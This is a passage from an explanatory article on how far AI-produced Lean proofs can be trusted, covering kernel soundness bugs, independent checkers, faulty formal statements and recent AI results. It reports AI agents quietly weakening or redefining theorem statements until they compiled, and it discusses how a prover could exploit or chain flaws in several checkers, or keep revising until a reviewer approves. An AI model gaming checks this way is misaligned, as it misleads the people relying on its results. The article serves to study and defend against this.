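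Lean4Lean had the same fault as the official kernel. Carneiro's *Lean4Lean* describes the checker as a close mirror of the official C++ code that does the same things in the same order, and it copied the missing check too. The similarity is deliberate, so that a proof about Lean4Lean is also good evidence about the official kernel, but it makes Lean4Lean a poor independent check on that kernel. The Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"* warns that it is "not really an independent implementation". The current version of Lean4Lean rejects all 97 of the arena's invalid proofs.

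### Other soundness bugs found with AI

Kumar's proof was one of several such discoveries in 2026. In March, people using Claude found seven proofs of `False` in Rocq. On July 22, three days before Kumar published, Lean's developers fixed a soundness bug that Patrick Hulin had found with GPT-5.6 Sol. For one kind of definition, the kernel did not reject free variables, which are symbols that nothing in the definition introduces. According to Lean's release notes, only a malicious program running in the same process as the kernel could exploit this bug. Such a program already has cruder ways to make Lean accept a bad proof. Hulin's bug did not affect the comparator.

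After the Collatz episode, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI examined the kernel with an AI system specialised in cybersecurity and found more bugs, which Lean's developers fixed in six changes. The release notes for Lean 4.33.0, published on August 10, list these six changes, the earlier fixes and some precautions, twelve changes in all.

| Type of change to the kernel | Number | Number that affected the comparator |
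|---|---|---|
| Fixes for soundness bugs | 5 | 2 |
| Fix for a possible soundness bug | 1 | 0 |
| Fixes for other mistakes | 2 | 0 |
| Extra checks as a precaution | 4 | – |

Five soundness bugs in one release is a lot for a program meant to be reliable. Carneiro notes that nobody ever reported one in the kernel of Lean 3, the previous major version. Part of the reason is that Lean 4's kernel has more features, but people also searched it much harder in 2026, with better tools. The number of reported bugs therefore partly reflects how hard people looked, and a checker with none may just be one that nobody has tried to break.

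The bugs don't seem to have damaged existing mathematics. In Lean's Kernel Arena, the repaired official kernel accepts the Arena's Mathlib test file, so the theorems in that file don't depend on the bugs. Lean stores its proofs, so anyone can repeat this check after each fix. The check takes about 34 minutes of processor time.

### A short "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem

In September the security firm Trail of Bits published a few lines of Lean that appeared to prove Fermat's Last Theorem and received Lean's blue check marks. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) explains that the firm found the underlying bug, which was not in the kernel, while trying out GPT-5.6 for code review.

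The bug was in a function that extracts part of a text, whose compiled version disagreed with its logical definition. For a single byte at an astronomically large position, the logical definition gave an empty text, while the compiled version gave the whole original text. A proof could therefore use ordinary evaluation to show that the extracted part was empty and native evaluation to show that it contained the words "a truly marvelous proof". An empty text would then equal a non-empty one, and any theorem can be proved in Lean from that contradiction.

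The kernel followed its rules, and the axiom audit reveals the trick by listing the compiled code's result as an extra axiom. Lean's developers merged a fix for the memory error about three hours after the report and removed the remaining disagreement within five days. But other compiled functions could have the same kind of fault. Carneiro calls native evaluation "unsound by design" and left it out of Lean4Lean.

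### The arithmetic of searching for a flaw

A flaw that one careful author would never meet can be a serious problem when an AI system makes millions of attempts. Suppose each attempt has a chance e of producing a false proof that the checker accepts. If the attempts are independent, the chance that N attempts all fail to do so is (1 − e)ᴺ. The chance of at least one false proof getting through is therefore

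1 − (1 − e)ᴺ

The table shows the result when e is one in a million.

| Attempts | Chance that at least one false proof passes |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 9.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 63% |
| 5,000,000 | 99.3% |

A second checker may have a different flaw, which each attempt also has a one-in-a-million chance of exploiting. If the two flaws are independent, an attempt gets past both checkers with probability e², or one in a trillion. A million attempts then have about a one-in-a-million chance of success, compared with 63% for a single checker.

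This protection depends on the flaws being unrelated. Suppose that 10% of the false proofs that fool one checker also fool the other, perhaps because their developers misread the same rule. Each attempt then has about a one in ten million chance of fooling both, and the chance that at least one of a million attempts succeeds is 9.5%, nearly 100,000 times the chance calculated for independent flaws. Lean4Lean added no protection against Kumar's bug because both it and the official kernel lacked the same check.

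The calculation also assumes that nobody deliberately targets both checkers. Someone who can test them separately needs about a million attempts to find a flaw in each, and can then try to combine the two flaws in a single proof. This takes roughly two million attempts instead of a trillion, so each extra checker adds to the work without multiplying it. The flaws have to be compatible, but this was easy in the Collatz proof. The official kernel ignored the phantom parameter, so the expression there could be whatever nanoda would accept.

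A capable model can also use the public code and bug reports of both checkers to look for flaws. Once someone reports a flaw publicly, an outdated checker gives almost no protection against a prover with access to the report. After the Collatz episode, Lean's developers urged anyone checking possibly malicious proofs to install the latest versions of both checkers.

People who train a learned prover can make a combined attack harder by rewarding only proofs that every checker accepts, and by not revealing which checker rejected a failed attempt. Training then reinforces an exploit only if it works against all the checkers at once. But this gives little protection if the prover has learned about the checkers' flaws from another source.

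### More checkers or a smaller kernel?

De Moura's main remedy is more independent checkers. He argues that the Collatz episode supports this, because the false proof needed two different bugs in two programs. The public website for the comparator now runs nanoda by default, and Lean's developers follow its updates daily. They also support people who look for bugs, write new kernels or work on verified ones.

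An extra check takes little computing time. In the arena, nanoda needs 16 minutes of processor time to check Mathlib, about half as long as the official kernel. AI also makes new checkers easier to write. The Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "vow-lean-kernel"* describes one that an agent wrote entirely with Claude Code, in a new programming language intended for AI agents. The page describes it as "sound-by-construction" on what it accepts, but the checker accepts two of the arena's invalid proofs. New checkers are most useful when their developers work separately and test them hard, because a single model that wrote ten of them might repeat the same mistake in each.

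Lawrence Paulson, one of the creators of Isabelle, wants a smaller kernel instead. Some systems keep complete proofs so that a second program can check them. In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) compares this to towing a spare car everywhere, only to find when your car breaks down that the spare doesn't work either. He prefers a design by the computer scientist Robin Milner, which Isabelle follows. The programming language ensures that only the kernel's functions can create objects of type "theorem", and each of these functions applies a rule of logic. Every theorem must therefore have come from valid steps, even if nobody kept a record of them.

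Paulson also objects to how much Lean's kernel takes as given. Set theory and simple type theory, the logic most Isabelle users work in, start from a few principles, and developers construct inductive types and recursive functions from them outside the kernel. A mistake makes the construction fail but can't introduce a contradiction, because the kernel still checks every step. Paulson borrows Bertrand Russell's comparison of assuming what you want to "theft" and deriving it to "honest toil", though he admits that the toil is grueling.

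Lean's history supports Paulson here. Lean 3 translated nested inductive types into simpler ones before they reached the kernel. Lean 4 moved this work into the kernel to make it faster, and Kumar's bug was in that code. Built-in projections, which nanoda mishandled, were also new in Lean 4. Nobody ran the kind of AI-assisted search on Lean 3 that people carried out in 2026, so its clean record is weaker evidence than it looks. Still, every independent checker also has to implement each kernel feature correctly.

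*Type Checking in Lean 4* describes the kernel's fast arithmetic on number literals as an optional extension, so removing it might be one way to simplify the kernel. A checker without it could work from the basic definition of a number, but would be far too slow for many proofs. Lean's developers have to weigh this loss of speed for every feature they might remove.

Paulson's case against stored proofs is weaker. He wrote on July 30 that he knew of no instance of an independent checker catching a soundness error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. Two days later, de Moura reported that nanoda had caught all the mistakes Selsam found, including one that could have got past the comparator if it ran only the official kernel. Paulson may still be right that no checker has exposed a bug that nobody was looking for. But if an AI-written proof had exploited one of these mistakes, nanoda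 would have rejected it.

Stored proofs also help protect against hostile code. Some people suggested preventing attacks like Kumar's by restricting what programs inside Lean can do. De Moura calls this misguided because an attacker can also write Lean's compiled files directly or alter its memory. He wants the kernel to run in a separate process and reject every bad definition on its own, which is possible only if it receives the complete proof. With Milner's design and no stored proof, a user has to run the prover's own code in the same process as the kernel and trust the programming language to keep the two apart. That is reasonable for a colleague's proof but risky for unreviewed code from an AI system.

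The two proposals are compatible. Lean 3 had stored proofs, several external checkers and a simpler kernel. Paulson doesn't claim that Isabelle is free of bugs either. He recommends that people who care most about soundness use HOL Light or HOL4, two proof assistants with very small kernels, or above all Candle, a verified version of HOL Light.

### Proving a checker correct

A third remedy is to verify the checker itself. For Lean4Lean, Carneiro wrote Lean's typing rules as a formal specification and set out to prove that the checker follows them, meaning that it accepts an expression as having a certain type only if the rules allow it.

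Carneiro found the soundness bug mentioned earlier when an attempt at such a proof failed. Lean stores a 20-bit number with each expression to show whether the expression depends on variables from outside it. Twenty bits can represent numbers only up to 1,048,575. If an expression needed a larger number, Lean reported an error but carried on with 0, which means no outside variables. The kernel could then treat an expression as constant when it wasn't, and so accept that two different things were equal. Carneiro's example contains an operation nested 2²⁴ times, or nearly 17 million. A proof has to cover such cases, which ordinary tests would hardly ever include.

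Carneiro has now verified the main functions that work out types and compare expressions. He has not yet verified the treatment of inductive types and projections, or the step that adds a new definition to Lean's record. The unverified parts include both features that Kumar's proof exploited. De Moura expects finishing the proof for inductive types would have exposed the kernel bug.

Sozeau, Forster and colleagues (2025), in *Correct and Complete Type Checking and Certified Erasure for Coq, in Coq*, verified a type checker for Rocq and found that the official one failed to accept some valid expressions. Their proofs are more complete than Lean4Lean's, but Carneiro points out that their checker can't yet handle Rocq's standard library because it lacks some features. Their work also assumes, without proof, that the check for which recursive functions are safe is correct, and that check has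 caused soundness bugs in the past. Carneiro worked in a different order, starting with a checker that could handle all of Mathlib and leaving many of the proofs for later.

The Kernel Arena also includes two verified kernels, con-leche, written in Lean, and con-ron, written in Rust. Neither gives a wrong answer there, but each gives no verdict on three of the invalid proofs and six of the valid ones. One of those six is named cedar, presumably after Amazon's language for access rules. Giving no verdict is much safer than accepting a false proof, but a user whose proof gets none has to go back to an unverified checker.

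A soundness proof for a checker also depends on several assumptions:

- **The formal rules describe Lean's logic correctly.** This is not always a settled matter. The arena has 30 corner cases for which its organisers prescribe no answer. In one, about the parameters of nested types, the official kernel rejects a file that nanoda and Lean4Lean accept.
- **The software that checked the soundness proof was right.** If Lean checked it, a bug in Lean could have let a false proof through. An honest developer is unlikely to exploit such a bug by accident, but if an AI system wrote the soundness proof, it makes sense to check it with several programs.
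- **The checker runs as its source code says it should.** Users still rely on the compiler and the hardware, and for a checker written in Lean they rely on Lean's runtime, where the lean-zip tests found an overflow.
- **Lean's rules are consistent.** A checker that follows inconsistent rules perfectly will accept a proof of `False`.

No proof inside Lean can remove the assumption that Lean's rules are consistent. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that a consistent formal system capable of basic arithmetic can't prove its own consistency. If someone proved in Lean that the rules never allow a proof of `False`, Lean would therefore be inconsistent and the proof would be worthless. Developers can prove in Lean that a checker follows the rules, but to prove that the rules are consistent they need a stronger assumption from outside Lean, such as the infinitely many inaccessible cardinals mentioned earlier.

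Gödel's theorem also makes it hard to prove that a checker always finishes. Carneiro thinks such a proof in Lean is unlikely, because similar proofs need assumptions about as strong as those for consistency. Lean's rules are also known to lead to an endless calculation on some expressions. Lean4Lean therefore stops after 1,000 nested calls of certain functions, a limit high enough to check all of Mathlib. Stopping early can make it reject a valid proof but not accept a false one.

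In practice, Gödel's limit has caused much less trouble than ordinary programming mistakes. De Moura stresses that Kumar's bug was an error in the implementation, not in Lean's theory. The overflow that Carneiro found and the missing check in nanoda were also programming errors. Gödel's theorem doesn't prevent anyone from proving that a checker follows Lean's rules, and a complete proof of this would rule out such errors.

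## OpenAI's ten results and whether a formal statement says what was meant

Even a checker that follows Lean's rules perfectly will accept a correct proof of the wrong statement. The risk is greater when the same model finds an argument and formalises it, as happened with ten results OpenAI published on August 1, 2026. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reports that an internal version of OpenAI's Astra model found all ten arguments, using tokens worth roughly $2,000 at the prices for its Sol model. People then prepared the manuscripts with the model's help, before the model formalised each result in Lean. OpenAI takes responsibility for the correctness of the proofs but credits the mathematics to the model.

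The Lean proofs came last, so anyone who wants to rely on them has to confirm that the Lean theorem matches the one in the manuscript.

### What reviewers found in the manuscripts

*A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) assessed 18 reports on the ten chapters, as they stood on August 27.

| Chapter and subject | Reports | Main reservation |
|---|---|---|
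| 1. How densely spheres can fill high-dimensional space | 2 | Reviewers did not rederive every estimate |
| 2. How large an error-correcting code can be | 2 | Some parts need a specialist |
| 3. A group that finite permutations can't approximate | 2 | Conventions in cited results need careful matching |
| 4. Connes's rigidity conjecture is false | 1 | Only one report |
| 5. How much arithmetic it takes to compute a permanent | 3 | The text should credit earlier methods more clearly |
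| 6. Quantum games played many times at once | 1 | The reviewers withdrew their objection |
| 7. Finding the closest point of a lattice is hard even approximately | 2 | Some calculations are abbreviated |
| 8. Ehrhart's conjecture about the volume of convex bodies | 2 | Key steps are too compressed to verify |
| 9. Colourings that avoid one-coloured triangles | 1 | Only one report |
| 10. Two conjectures about graphs | 2 | One calculation lacks its steps |

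Reviewers reported only one outright error in a main argument, in Chapter 6, and they were mistaken because they had read a corrupted formula. The chapter is about games in which two players who share quantum entanglement answer a referee's questions. One lemma has a condition on the players' average chance of losing a round. The manuscript writes W for winning and puts a bar over it for losing. Software that extracted the text from the PDF dropped the bar, so the reviewers read a condition about winning and objected to it. Their objection was plausible for the altered formula, but OpenAI had never stated that formula. The reviewers made the same kind of mistake as someone who proves a faulty formal statement.

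The reservation about Chapter 8 still holds. One reviewer asked for minor revisions, while the other asked for major ones because several steps in the analysis were too brief to check. Neither found a counterexample, so Sienicki and Sienicki classify the chapter as incompletely verified.

Later research supports some of the other chapters. OpenAI showed that finding the closest lattice point is hard even if the answer may be up to n^(1/400) times as far away as the closest point, where n is the dimension. Zhao Song's follow-up raises the exponent to almost 1/8. Any method that met OpenAI's stricter limit would also meet Song's, so Song's theorem implies OpenAI's, provided both use the same definitions. Another mathematician independently found a pair of groups that refutes Connes's conjecture, which supports Chapter 4. However, the pair doesn't confirm OpenAI's formal theorem that an infinite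 family of such groups exists.

The audit also has limits. Its authors organised the review project, wrote some of the reports and used AI to help prepare the audit. The 18 reports may not have come from 18 independent reviewers.

Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish the theorem stated in Lean from the one in the manuscript and from the achievement announced. They note that the repository lists no `sorry` in the main formal results. Some of the reports examine how well the Lean theorems match the manuscripts, but the audit gives no chapter-by-chapter verdict. The audit therefore supports the written arguments better than it supports using the Lean proofs as evidence for them.

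### Four ways to prove the wrong thing

A formal statement can go wrong although each line looks reasonable. One way is to impose conditions that nothing satisfies. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, describe a competition problem about the shortest period of a repeating sequence. A simplified version of the mistake looks like this:

```lean
def Period (w : Nat → Nat) (p : Nat) : Prop := ∀ k, w (k + p) = w k

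theorem shortest (w : Nat → Nat) (p : Nat) (pos : 0 < p)
    (least : ∀ q < p, ¬ Period w q) : 1 + 1 = 3 :=
  False.elim (least 0 pos (fun _ => rfl))
```

The condition `least` is supposed to mean that no number q smaller than p is a period. But 0 is smaller than p, and shifting any sequence by 0 places leaves it unchanged, so 0 always counts as a period. No sequence meets the condition, so the theorem holds with any conclusion, including 1 + 1 = 3. Requiring q to be positive fixes this.

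A missing hypothesis causes a different problem by making the statement stronger than its author intended. Suppose someone formalises the Collatz conjecture for every `n : Nat` and forgets to exclude 0. Half of 0 is 0, so a sequence that starts there never reaches 1. A prover can disprove this version in a few lines, while the real conjecture remains open.

*From Pen-and-Paper to Machine-Checked Proofs* (Mejari, Piga and Forgione, 2026) gives an engineering example in which a measurement y is a known input φ times an unknown number θ, so dividing y by φ should recover θ. Lean defines division by zero as 0, so if φ is 0 and θ is 5, then y is 0 and the estimate is 0 instead of 5. The theorem that y/φ equals θ is therefore false without the hypothesis φ ≠ 0, and anyone who tries to prove it will discover the omission. If a proof succeeds without a hypothesis, the result is more general than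 intended, which is harmless.

A definition can also be so strict that only the zero function satisfies it. Mathematicians often study functions that shrink rapidly far from the origin. A typical condition is that for every power k there is a constant C such that |x|ᵏ · |f(x)| ≤ C for all x. The bell curve e^(−x²) satisfies this. If someone writes "for every C > 0" instead of "there is a constant C", then the case k = 0 requires |f(x)| to be at most C for every positive C, so f(x) is 0 for every x.

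If these functions describe how a fluid is moving at the start, only a fluid at rest qualifies. Proving that every such fluid flows smoothly forever is then trivial. Searching for contradictory conditions doesn't reveal this mistake, because the zero function satisfies the definition.

The last example requires only a change of notation. Rute (2025), in *A better Lean checker*, points out that Lean accepts a file like this:

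```lean
local instance : Add Nat := ⟨Nat.mul⟩
theorem surprise : 1 + 0 = 0 := by rfl
```

The first line makes Lean read `+` as multiplication, so the theorem states that 1 times 0 is 0, which is true. The file compiles and passes the axiom audit and replay, and Lean's own commands display the theorem as `1 + 0 = 0`. Rute proposed an official tool that compares a proof with a statement someone else has written, and the comparator now does this.

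### Hundreds of certified defects in benchmarks

Faulty statements are common enough to affect the scores that developers publish. Ammanamanchi and colleagues audited five collections of Lean problems that developers use to compare learned provers. They ran automatic checkers on all 10,318 statements in the collections' 13 versions.

One checker looks for subtraction on natural numbers, where 2 − 5 is 0. When it finds a − b, it tries to prove from the theorem's hypotheses that b is no larger than a, and warns only if it can't. Others look for unguarded division by zero, search for concrete values that make a theorem false, or try to show that its hypotheses contradict each other.

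The checkers produced 4,833 findings. Most are warnings that a person needs to investigate, but 398 are certified, meaning they come with mechanical proof that something is wrong. Half of the certified findings (199) are axioms in the ProverBench collection. A prover can cite such an axiom instead of proving anything. Another 79 are counterexamples. FormalMath, the largest collection, has 141 certified defects among 5,560 statements.

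The figure of 398 can count one mistake several times, because some of the 13 versions are copies of one another. It therefore doesn't measure how many different problems are faulty. But the checkers never compare a Lean statement with the original problem, so they miss every sensible statement that means something else. For example, one formal version includes only the inequality to be proved and leaves out the second half of the problem, which is to find when the two sides are equal.

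Sometimes the original problem is wrong. One problem in ProverBench gives the whole-number solutions of x² + y² − 1 = 4xy by the formula x + u√3 = (2 + √3)ⁿ, where u = y − 2x. For n = 1 this gives x = 2, u = 1 and y = 5, but then the left side of the equation is 28 and the right side is 40. The correct formula swaps x and u. For n = 1 it gives x = 1, u = 2 and y = 4, and both sides are 16. A faithful translation of the printed problem would be impossible to prove.

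Defects in formal statements can raise or lower a prover's score. The researchers corrected 20 statements that were impossible to prove. Two provers had solved none of the originals, but one solved three of the corrected versions and the other solved two. Statements that are weaker than intended raise scores instead. When other researchers repaired such statements in the collection ProofNet, provers solved fewer of them. Nobody noticed that the Lean version of Erdős Problem 124 was too weak until an AI system called Aristotle found a trivial proof of it.

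Auditors can misjudge a statement too. Ammanamanchi and colleagues' main example of a missing hypothesis is a textbook exercise about a linear map T from a space V. The exercise is to show that V has a subspace that T maps onto T's whole range and that shares only the zero vector with the set of vectors T sends to zero. The Lean version omits the textbook's condition that V is finite-dimensional, which the researchers say the theorem needs. But the axiom of choice, which Lean includes, guarantees such a subspace in any dimension, so the Lean version isn't defective, though it differs from the exercise.

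### What one hypothesis changes in the Navier–Stokes problem

On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced that about 10,000 agents had solved a version of the Navier–Stokes problem in 88 hours. Formalising and checking the proof in Lean took another 17 hours, according to Gusev and Bernal Neira. The equations describe a fluid with velocity u, pressure p and viscosity ν:

∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u = νΔu − ∇p + f

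The fluid is also incompressible, so as much flows into any region as flows out. The last term, f, is an outside force, such as stirring. OpenAI proved that with a suitable smooth force, a flow that starts smoothly can reach infinite speeds in finite time, which mathematicians call blow-up.

The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for solving the problem. Its official description, by Charles Fefferman, contains four statements, and a proof of any one of them counts as a solution.

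| | Fluid filling all of space | Fluid in a repeating pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Without a force, every smooth start leads to a flow that stays smooth forever | A | B |
| For some smooth start and smooth force, no flow stays smooth forever | C | D |

OpenAI's theorem addresses C and D, the versions with a force. It leaves A and B, the versions without one, open, since a fluid might blow up only when a force acts on it. Gusev and Bernal Neira note that most people mean A and B when they speak of "the Navier–Stokes problem". Someone who read only headlines could believe that OpenAI had proved more than it did, even though its theorem addresses the problem as the prize words it. The Clay Institute said that the problem "has apparently been settled", and OpenAI said it would not claim the prize.

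On November 20, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge released a proof of blow-up without an outside force, as Terence Tao describes in "Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity..." (November 2026). This is the stronger result because a flow that blows up by itself contradicts A or B, depending on whether the fluid fills space or repeats, and also establishes C or D, since zero is a smooth force.

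The word "smooth" matters as much as the force. Consider a much simpler equation, x′ = −x + f, where x′ is the rate at which x changes. To make its solution blow up at time 1, pick x = 1/(1 − t) and calculate the force that it requires:

f = x′ + x = 1/(1 − t)² + 1/(1 − t)

The equation holds and x becomes infinite, but f does too, because it was chosen to produce the blow-up. The same trick works for Navier–Stokes, where anyone can write down an incompressible flow that blows up and then compute the force that would produce it. OpenAI's theorem is hard because its force stays smooth at the moment of blow-up. If a Lean statement required smoothness only before that moment, a prover could use the trick, and the result would be almost worthless.

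The prize statements also require that no smooth flow exists for all time. A proof that finds one flow that blows up must therefore also exclude a different flow, with the same start and force, that stays smooth. A reader who compares the Lean theorem with the prize wording has to check that the theorem covers this requirement. Gusev and Bernal Neira count comparing the Lean statement with the mathematical claim as part of reviewing OpenAI's 166-page report.

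### Fixing the statement in advance

The comparator protects against a prover that changes the statement, provided someone else wrote the statement first. Rute (2025), in *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems*, called for such challenge files for many open problems, but warned that the files may contain mistakes. Timothy Chow replied that famous conjectures are the easier case, because many people can examine their formal versions over several years. A lemma in a new preprint has not had that scrutiny, and an ordinary referee can hardly tell whether its Lean version means the same thing.

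Some of OpenAI's ten results settle well-known questions, which outsiders could have stated formally years earlier. Others are new bounds, which nobody could have stated exactly before the model found them. For those, the best available substitute for a statement written in advance is one written afterwards by someone who has read the manuscript but not the Lean proof.

People are now building a stock of formal statements. Xena's *The Annals Challenge* presents 50 recent theorems from the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, stated in Lean by Kevin Buzzard's team. They cover about a fifth of the papers the journal has published since 2020. The team first had to add many new definitions to Mathlib, so even a one-line theorem statement can require a lot of preparation.

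The Palomar registry, which opened in August 2026, applies the same separation to finished proofs. Terence Tao, one of its advisers, explains in *Palomar* (What's new) that people who don't know Lean well find it hard to tell whether a collection of files proves what its authors claim. Palomar therefore asks for two files. The first, a challenge file of at most 1,000 lines, contains the theorem and the definitions it needs. The second connects this statement to the proof, which can be any length. The comparator then checks the pair.

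At 100 lines an hour, a person could read the longest permitted statement in ten hours. The submission must also name its sources and describe how faithful the formal version is to them. According to Palomar's instructions, passing the automatic check doesn't establish this faithfulness. In February, *VibeRegistry / slopnet* (GasStationManager, 2026) proposed a smaller project in which human experts would confirm that each formal statement matches the literature.

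### Reading the definitions behind a quantum theorem

A short statement can still depend on a long chain of definitions. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP*=RE* (Lu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes a project that formalized every definition in such a chain. The theorem MIP* = RE is about a referee who questions two all-powerful provers that share quantum entanglement. It shows that the referee can verify any fact a computer could eventually confirm, such as that a certain program stops.

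The proof relies on a test of whether the provers' answers all come from one polynomial. A gap in the analysis of an earlier test had affected several published results, so the replacement was a natural target for formalisation. AI agents wrote the whole 126,367-line Lean proof in 63 days.

When agents got stuck, they sometimes changed the statement until they could prove it. Lu and colleagues call this statement drift and give several examples:

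- A lemma should have produced measurements close to a given one, in the same space. An early version also accepted a trivial measurement in an unrelated one-dimensional space. It compiled but was useless for the next step.
- The paper proves that two expressions are equal. An agent defined the first expression as the second, so the equation was true by definition.
- A lemma was supposed to construct an object with certain properties. An agent added a hypothesis that such an object exists.

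An added hypothesis of this kind is hard to notice from a count of the remaining `sorry` placeholders. On April 29, 114 of the 283 theorems and definitions linked to the paper were not fully formalised, but the project looked almost finished because only one `sorry` remained. When the team restored the intended statements, the count rose to ten. The agents filled the last one on May 23.

The team then added automatic checks for recurring mistakes. One flags any theorem whose hypotheses repeat its conclusion. At the end, an author of the original paper on the test compared the main theorem with the published one. The author and the team also read the definitions behind it down to Lean's primitives, the basic notions that Lean doesn't define in terms of anything else. At that level, redefined notation is easy to see, because a reader who expects a plus sign to mean addition finds multiplication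 instead.

The final statement deliberately differs from the published theorem, because the formalisation showed that two of the published conditions needed correcting. One correction was to require that a certain number k be positive. Mejari and colleagues found a similar problem in a textbook lemma about recovering random noise from a measured signal. They found a counterexample to the lemma's formula, which the textbook's wording suggests always works, and proved that the formula works with probability 1. In such cases the formal version should follow what is true, and whoever writes it should explain where it departs from the source.

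Readers can also test a definition by proving things that ought to follow from it. An attempt to prove that e^(−x²) shrinks rapidly would fail under the faulty definition above and expose the mistake at once. For the theorem about shortest periods, a useful test would be to try to prove that the sequence 0, 1, 0, 1, … with p = 2 meets the conditions. These tests take little effort now that AI can write the proofs, but they work best when someone who understands the subject chooses them.

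### Can an AI model judge faithfulness?

Expert reviewers won't keep up with the volume of new results. When Sienicki and Sienicki surveyed the reports, reviewers had been working on OpenAI's ten manuscripts for almost four weeks. Fountoulakis, Melnichenko and colleagues (2026) report in *Trustworthy Numerical Software in the Age of AI* that OpenAI released another 722 machine-generated manuscripts on October 6. At the same pace, the reviewers would need more than five years to review those.

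The Tau Ceti library, which started in July 2026 and aims to formalise as much standard mathematics as possible, therefore leaves the reviewing to AI. AI agents also write all the mathematics, while people decide what the library should cover and write the review instructions. The instructions tell reviewers to look for statements that differ from the intended mathematics, statements that are vacuously true, and difficulties that an author has moved elsewhere instead of resolving. The organisers accept that definitions written by AI are untrustworthy at first.

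How much people have to trust the reviewing model depends on its verdict. If the model reports that a theorem's conditions contradict each other, it can supply a proof of the contradiction for Lean to check. If it reports a missing hypothesis, it can often supply a counterexample. People can check the proof or counterexample without trusting the model. But if the model reports no problems, there is usually nothing to check, and anyone who accepts the verdict is relying on the model's track record.

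Ammanamanchi and colleagues measured such a record on 92 problems with known faults. GPT-5.2 found 91% of the faults, but only 24% of its alarms were correct. It was weakest at spotting mistakes in the original problems and only slightly better at spotting translations that misrepresent them. Newer models are much more capable, so these rates are probably out of date, but the rates still show why it makes sense to treat alarms as leads for further checking.

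Missed faults are the greater danger in a large library. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 500 of its definitions are faulty and the reviewer catches 91% of them. The other 45 faulty definitions remain. A second model trained on similar texts may miss many of the same ones.

Repeated review adds another risk. In Tau Ceti, authors can revise rejected work and resubmit it. An agent that keeps revising until the reviewer approves may produce a faithful statement or one with an error the reviewer can't detect. Training a prover against a flawed checker has the same effect. The organisers are testing ways to measure review quality with human and AI judges, which should help if the human judges regularly examine statements that the AI reviewers approved.

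So using an AI reviewer means partly trusting a model again. That is acceptable for intermediate lemmas whose definitions the final statement doesn't use, as in the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. It is harder to justify for the final statement of an important result, which is usually short enough for several people to read.

Tau Ceti's organisers expect people to come to trust its definitions mainly by using them, as in ordinary mathematics. When people prove further theorems with a definition and connect it to other fields, a mistake in it is likely to cause problems. Until then, Palomar lets theorem statements use Tau Ceti's definitions but flags them prominently, because they give the reader more to check.

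## The Riemann hypothesis and a proof of 17 million lines

A formal theorem is easiest to check when its statement is short and uses only definitions that experts examined before anyone had a proof. The Riemann hypothesis met both conditions. Its formal statement had been in Mathlib for more than a year when, on November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof he had found with Claude. The proof fills 17,374,215 lines of Lean in 175,187 files, and no person had read it through. Alpöge published only a four-page note with it. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct.

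### What Riemann conjectured

In 1859 Bernhard Riemann studied the zeta function, which for numbers s greater than 1 is an infinite sum:

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

Leonhard Euler had shown that multiplying the factors 1/(1 − 1/pˢ) for all primes p gives the same result, so the function contains information about the primes. Riemann extended it to complex numbers a + bi, where i is the square root of −1 and a is the real part. He found that the points where the function is zero determine how far the number of primes up to x differs from a smooth estimate. Each zero adds a wave to this difference, and the wave's height grows roughly like xᵃ, where a is the zero's real part.

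The zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on are easy to find and hardly affect the count of primes. Riemann conjectured that all the others have real part 1/2. If he was right, their waves grow only about as fast as √x, which keeps the number of primes close to the estimate.

Alpöge and Claude also proved a generalised version, for Dirichlet L-functions. A Dirichlet L-function is the zeta sum with each term multiplied by a value from a repeating cycle. For example, the cycle 1, 0, −1, 0 gives 1 − 1/3ˢ + 1/5ˢ − 1/7ˢ + …, which mathematicians use to compare the primes that leave remainder 1 when divided by 4 with those that leave remainder 3.

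### How Alpöge and Claude found the proof

Claude had earlier failed to prove the hypothesis, though Anthropic reports that the attempt produced a related new result. Alpöge began concentrated work on October 6, according to Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026). He guided the research through several approaches. On November 15 a combination of methods led to the breakthrough, and the generalised version followed the next day.

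thezvi, in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Alpöge's note, in which he describes the argument as a descendant of one by Sergei Stepanov. Stepanov's method proves an analogue of the hypothesis, which comes down to counting the solutions of an equation in a finite number system. Suppose there are N solutions. Stepanov builds a polynomial of degree D that is zero at every solution with multiplicity m, meaning roughly that its first m − 1 derivatives are zero there too. A polynomial has at most D zeros, counted with multiplicity, so mN ≤ D and N is at most D/m. The higher the multiplicity, the tighter the bound.

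Whole numbers have no derivatives, so this trick doesn't carry over directly. Claude's substitute was a chain of theta lifts, a known way of turning one highly symmetric function into another. Each lift imitates one unit of multiplicity. For a sum over primes up to X, Claude suggested a chain of about √X lifts. Alpöge expected this length alone to astonish other mathematicians.

*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an illustrated guide to the Lean files, divides the argument into three stages. Simplified, they work like this:

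1. The chains of theta lifts, together with a great deal of other number theory, give an upper limit on certain weighted sums over primes. For any small ε, the sums stay below x^(1/2 + 9ε) for every x between some Y and Y^(3/2), and there are such stretches for arbitrarily large Y.
2. Suppose the zeta function had a zero with real part 0.6. It would add a wave of height about x^0.6 to these sums. With ε at 0.01 the limit is x^0.59, so far enough out a peak of the wave would exceed it. The proof also has to ensure that waves from other zeros can't hide this one. Since ε can be as small as you like, no zero has a real part above 1/2.
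3. A symmetry of the zeta function pairs each zero s that matters with another at 1 − s. A zero with real part 0.4 would have a partner with real part 0.6, which the second stage rules out. That leaves only 1/2.

Nearly all the difficulty is in the first stage. The guide's makers separately checked the deduction from the upper limit to the hypothesis, with the limit as an explicit assumption.

### Mathlib's statement, clause by clause

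The theorem that Alpöge's files prove is Mathlib's own version of the hypothesis. Slightly rearranged, it looks like this:

```lean
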